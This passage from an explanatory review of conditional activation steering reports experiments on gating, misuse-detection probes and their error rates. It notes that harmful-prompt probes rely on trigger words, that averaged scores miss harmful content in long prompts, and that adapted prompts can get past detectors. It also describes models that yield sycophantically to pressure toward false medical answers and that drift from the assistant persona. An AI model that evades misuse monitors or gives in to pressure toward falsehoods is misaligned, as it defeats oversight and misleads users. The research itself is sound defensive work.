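Constant steering made most of these models refuse almost everything. Conditional steering kept refusals of harmless prompts within 7 points of the unsteered rate. However, every model except the larger Qwen refused harmful prompts less often than under constant steering, by 7 to 16 points.

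The harmful and harmless prompts were fairly easy to tell apart. Lee and colleagues generated the harmful training prompts as variations on prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark that also supplied the harmful test prompts. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. The table therefore provides little evidence about harmless questions with alarming words, on which a harm detector is most likely to make mistakes.

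CAST also checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the model begins to loop halfway through an answer, the prompt may have contained no sign of it, in which case the intervention stays off. A false detection on the prompt affects every token of the answer.

### Checking at every step

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of steering instead of turning it fully on or off. At each token, a small classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the method applies that fraction of the steering. To reduce toxic text, they trained the classifier on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

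The comparison used the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by over 5% or lowering MMLU by over 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with constant contrastive steering, 11.1% with CAST and 9.8% when DSAS controlled the contrastive vector. But in Gemma-2-2B, CAST left toxicity at 14.1%, while constant steering lowered it to 4.5% and DSAS to 3.5%. Steering with a condition can apparently reduce toxicity less than steering without one, although CAST and the contrastive method may have differed in more than the condition.

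#### Choosing dimensions as well as moments

CAST and DSAS still push on every entry of the activation once they decide to steer. In *GAPS* (2026), Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues added two gates that select among these entries, of which Gemma-3-4B has 2,560:

- The separability gate is fixed in advance. It keeps an entry only if its values on toxic and non-toxic examples differ reliably.
- The posterior gate runs at every step. It steers an entry only if the entry's current value is more typical of toxic text than of non-toxic text.

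Suppose an entry averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread around both. The posterior gate steers it when its value is above 1. At 0.4 the entry already looks harmless, so steering it would only move the activation away from its normal range.

The full update is

h′ = h + αg(m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ v)

where g is the reading from CAST or DSAS, m₁ and m₂ are lists of ones and zeros from the two new gates, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. The MMLU column is the average probability of the correct option.

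| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 |
| CAST with both gates | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| DSAS with the posterior gate | 1.26% | 15.29 | 0.572 |
| DSAS with both gates | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |

A rate of 0.48% means 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 176 for DSAS alone. Some of that reduction came from using more of the allowed loss, since perplexity was also higher. The row with only the posterior gate is a cleaner comparison, because it has about a third of the toxicity of DSAS alone with lower perplexity and almost the same MMLU score. Choosing entries therefore seems to reduce the collateral damage from steering.

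In Qwen-3-1.7B, adding both gates to DSAS lowered toxicity from 4.06% to 2.32%. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test written math.

#### A limit instead of a switch

A single direction can serve as both detector and correction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction v that runs from other personas toward a model's usual character as a helpful assistant. The method, activation capping, keeps the activation from falling below a level τ along that direction:

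h′ = h + max(τ − v·h, 0)v

If τ is 5, the method adds 2 units of v to an activation that contains 3 and leaves one that contains 7 unchanged. Fixing the feature at 5 would also lower the 7 to 5.

In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests, including GSM8K. The researchers chose which layers to cap and at what level by comparing results on these same kinds of tests, so results on new tests might be slightly worse.

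The chosen level was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so capping probably changes many activations that need no correction, but usually by very little. Capping acts at every token, so it can also respond to gradual changes. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the models drifted away from the assistant character even though nobody was trying to make them misbehave, and a check on the opening prompt would have missed this.

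### Answers rescued and answers harmed

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) counted the individual answers that a gate spoils, which averages don't show. They gave two models a patient record and a question about it, then sent four increasingly insistent messages pushing a false answer. The last message claimed that a named doctor had confirmed that answer.

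One detector checks the newest user message for false claims, and another checks it for pressure. Each sets the strength of its own steering on a few attention heads, and the steering fades after the first few tokens of the reply. A conversation counts as rescued if the steered model kept giving the correct answer for longer than the unsteered one, and as harmed if it stopped sooner.

| Outcome, out of 600 conversations | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
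|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 551 | 487 |
| Harmed | 12 | 48 |

That is about 46 rescues per harmed conversation in MedGemma, but only 10 in Gemma. A conversation counts as rescued even if the model gave in one message later, so the first row can include conversations in which the model still gave in.

On ordinary questions, the detector for false claims switched on about 4% of the time and the one for pressure about 2%. The steered answers had almost the same meaning as the unsteered ones. Tripathi and colleagues did not test constant steering, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse it would have made ordinary answers.

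A user who objects may also be right. The team inserted a wrong answer into 100 conversations and had the user ask the model to check the record again. The detectors responded strongly to these justified objections too. In MedGemma, the detector for false claims averaged 0.99 out of 1. MedGemma rejected information that the record supported in only two cases, and Gemma in none. The false alarms therefore did little visible harm, perhaps because the vectors steer the model toward what the record supports rather than toward repeating its earlier answer. But the team counted only explicit denials, not how many wrong answers the models corrected.

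#### When the detector supplies the answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found a much higher rate of harm. They gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked which task was paired with one of the names. A probe decoded an answer from the residual stream. Whenever this answer differed from the model's, the method steered the model toward the probe's answer.

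Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. But the models kept only 64 to 97% of the answers they had previously got right. When the researchers replaced the probe's answer with the true one, the models kept every correct answer, so all of the harm came from the probe's mistakes.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose a method corrects 60% of wrong answers and keeps 80% of right ones. If the model originally gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the method corrects 300 answers and spoils 100. If the model gets 900 right, the method corrects 60 and spoils 180. In practice, a probe may agree more often with a more accurate model, and the two most accurate models in the experiment still improved slightly.

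In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on models judging whether arguments are logically valid. Steering one way helped with valid arguments, and steering the other way helped with invalid ones. No constant setting improved Llama-3.2-3B. They then compared each new activation with stored examples and chose the steering direction by a vote among the nearest ones. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, compared with 81.0% for a version of CAST. In Qwen2.5-3B, neither method changed accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

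In this method, the detector has to determine whether the argument is valid, which is the same task the model was given. The probe that reads the paired task also has to solve the model's task. These experiments show that a model can represent an answer internally without outputting it, and that steering can make the model output that answer. They are weaker evidence about whether a gate can protect unrelated tasks.

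### How small error rates add up

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it switches on if few prompts need steering. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts need it, and the detector switches on for 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Suppose also that steering lowers accuracy by 10 points wherever it is used.

| | Need steering | Don't need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 95 | 198 | 293 |
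| Not steered | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Ordinary prompts would lose 10 points on average with constant steering, but they lose 0.2 points with the detector. However, only 95 of the 293 prompts it steered (32%) needed steering, and it missed five others that did.

In general, if a share p of prompts needs steering, the detector catches a share t of them, and it misfires on a share f of the others, the fraction of steered prompts that needed it is

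pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Catching all 100 prompts would raise this fraction only from 32% to 34%, while halving the misfires would raise it to 49%. With the same detector, it would be 84% if 10% of prompts needed steering instead of 1%. Testing a detector on roughly equal numbers of prompts that do and don't need steering, as many experiments do, therefore makes it look far better than it would be when few prompts need steering.

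Misfires also probably cluster on prompts that resemble the target, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses, so the loss on those prompts would be larger than the overall average of 0.2 points. If half of the 198 misfires fell on a group of 500 such prompts, that group would lose about 2 points on average, ten times the overall figure.

Checking every token gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. If it misfired independently on one token in 1,000, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one misfire. But each misfire would affect only one step, so the damage could still be smaller than from one wrong decision about the prompt, which would affect the whole answer.

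### Unfamiliar inputs

These calculations treat error rates as fixed, but those rates can change sharply when the inputs do. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained detectors in Llama-3.1-8B to recognize high-stakes situations from short synthetic messages. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.993 on new messages of the same kind to 0.774 on real multi-turn conversations. The AUROC of the best deception detector fell from 1.000 to 0.706 on role-play scenarios, though similar detectors have done much better in larger models.

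A detector may fail because it has learned something other than what its label suggests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful prompts relied on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. Such a probe could flag a question about how to kill a Python process and miss a harmful request in plain language. A detector can also fail because the signal changes form. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an answer is correct, and found that those trained on other text worked less well on a new kind of text. Probes trained on the new text still worked, which shows that the information was still there.

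A detector can also miss harmful content in a long prompt if it averages its score over all tokens. In a 20,000-token prompt, 20 harmful tokens that each score 10 add only 0.01 to the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, reduced this problem with detectors that take the highest score instead. The detectors also needed varied training data to handle other kinds of unfamiliar input.

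They further reduced errors by using the probe only for clear cases and sending uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a separate language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error ranges were wide. The probes flag misuse, but the same arrangement could control when to apply steering. People who deliberately adapted their prompts could still get past these detectors.

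Detection can also come too late for steering. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layers for steering came well before the best layer for detection in two of the three behaviors they studied. For high-stakes situations, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 and detection at layer 20. By the time the detector has a reading, the current token has already passed the layers where steering would help. The developer must then process the text again, wait for the next token, or accept a weaker detector from an earlier layer.

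### What a gate can't protect

A gate protects only the prompts on which it stays closed. When it opens, the model runs with the same intervention, and any damage to math or fluency can return. For example, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used a DSAS gate when steering a model away from bananas. An unrelated story continued normally, but a word problem about a monkey eating bananas turned into nonsense about text files. Siu and colleagues likewise found that conditional steering left some side effects in place.

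The damage is hardest to avoid when a wanted and an unwanted behavior depend on the same mechanism at the same moment. Suppose the toy network is stuck repeating a line of code while the next token must be a variable name from earlier in the program. Detectors A and C both output 1. Setting M to zero stops the loop but loses the name, and leaving M unchanged keeps both the name and the loop. No rule for when to change M can stop the loop and keep the name, however accurate the detector is.

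Choosing among dimensions, as GAPS does, helps only if the two uses depend on different dimensions of the activation. Because of superposition, at least some pairs of tasks probably depend on the same ones. For those pairs, a developer would have to alter what reaches M, for example by cutting the connection from A, which works only if A drives the loop.
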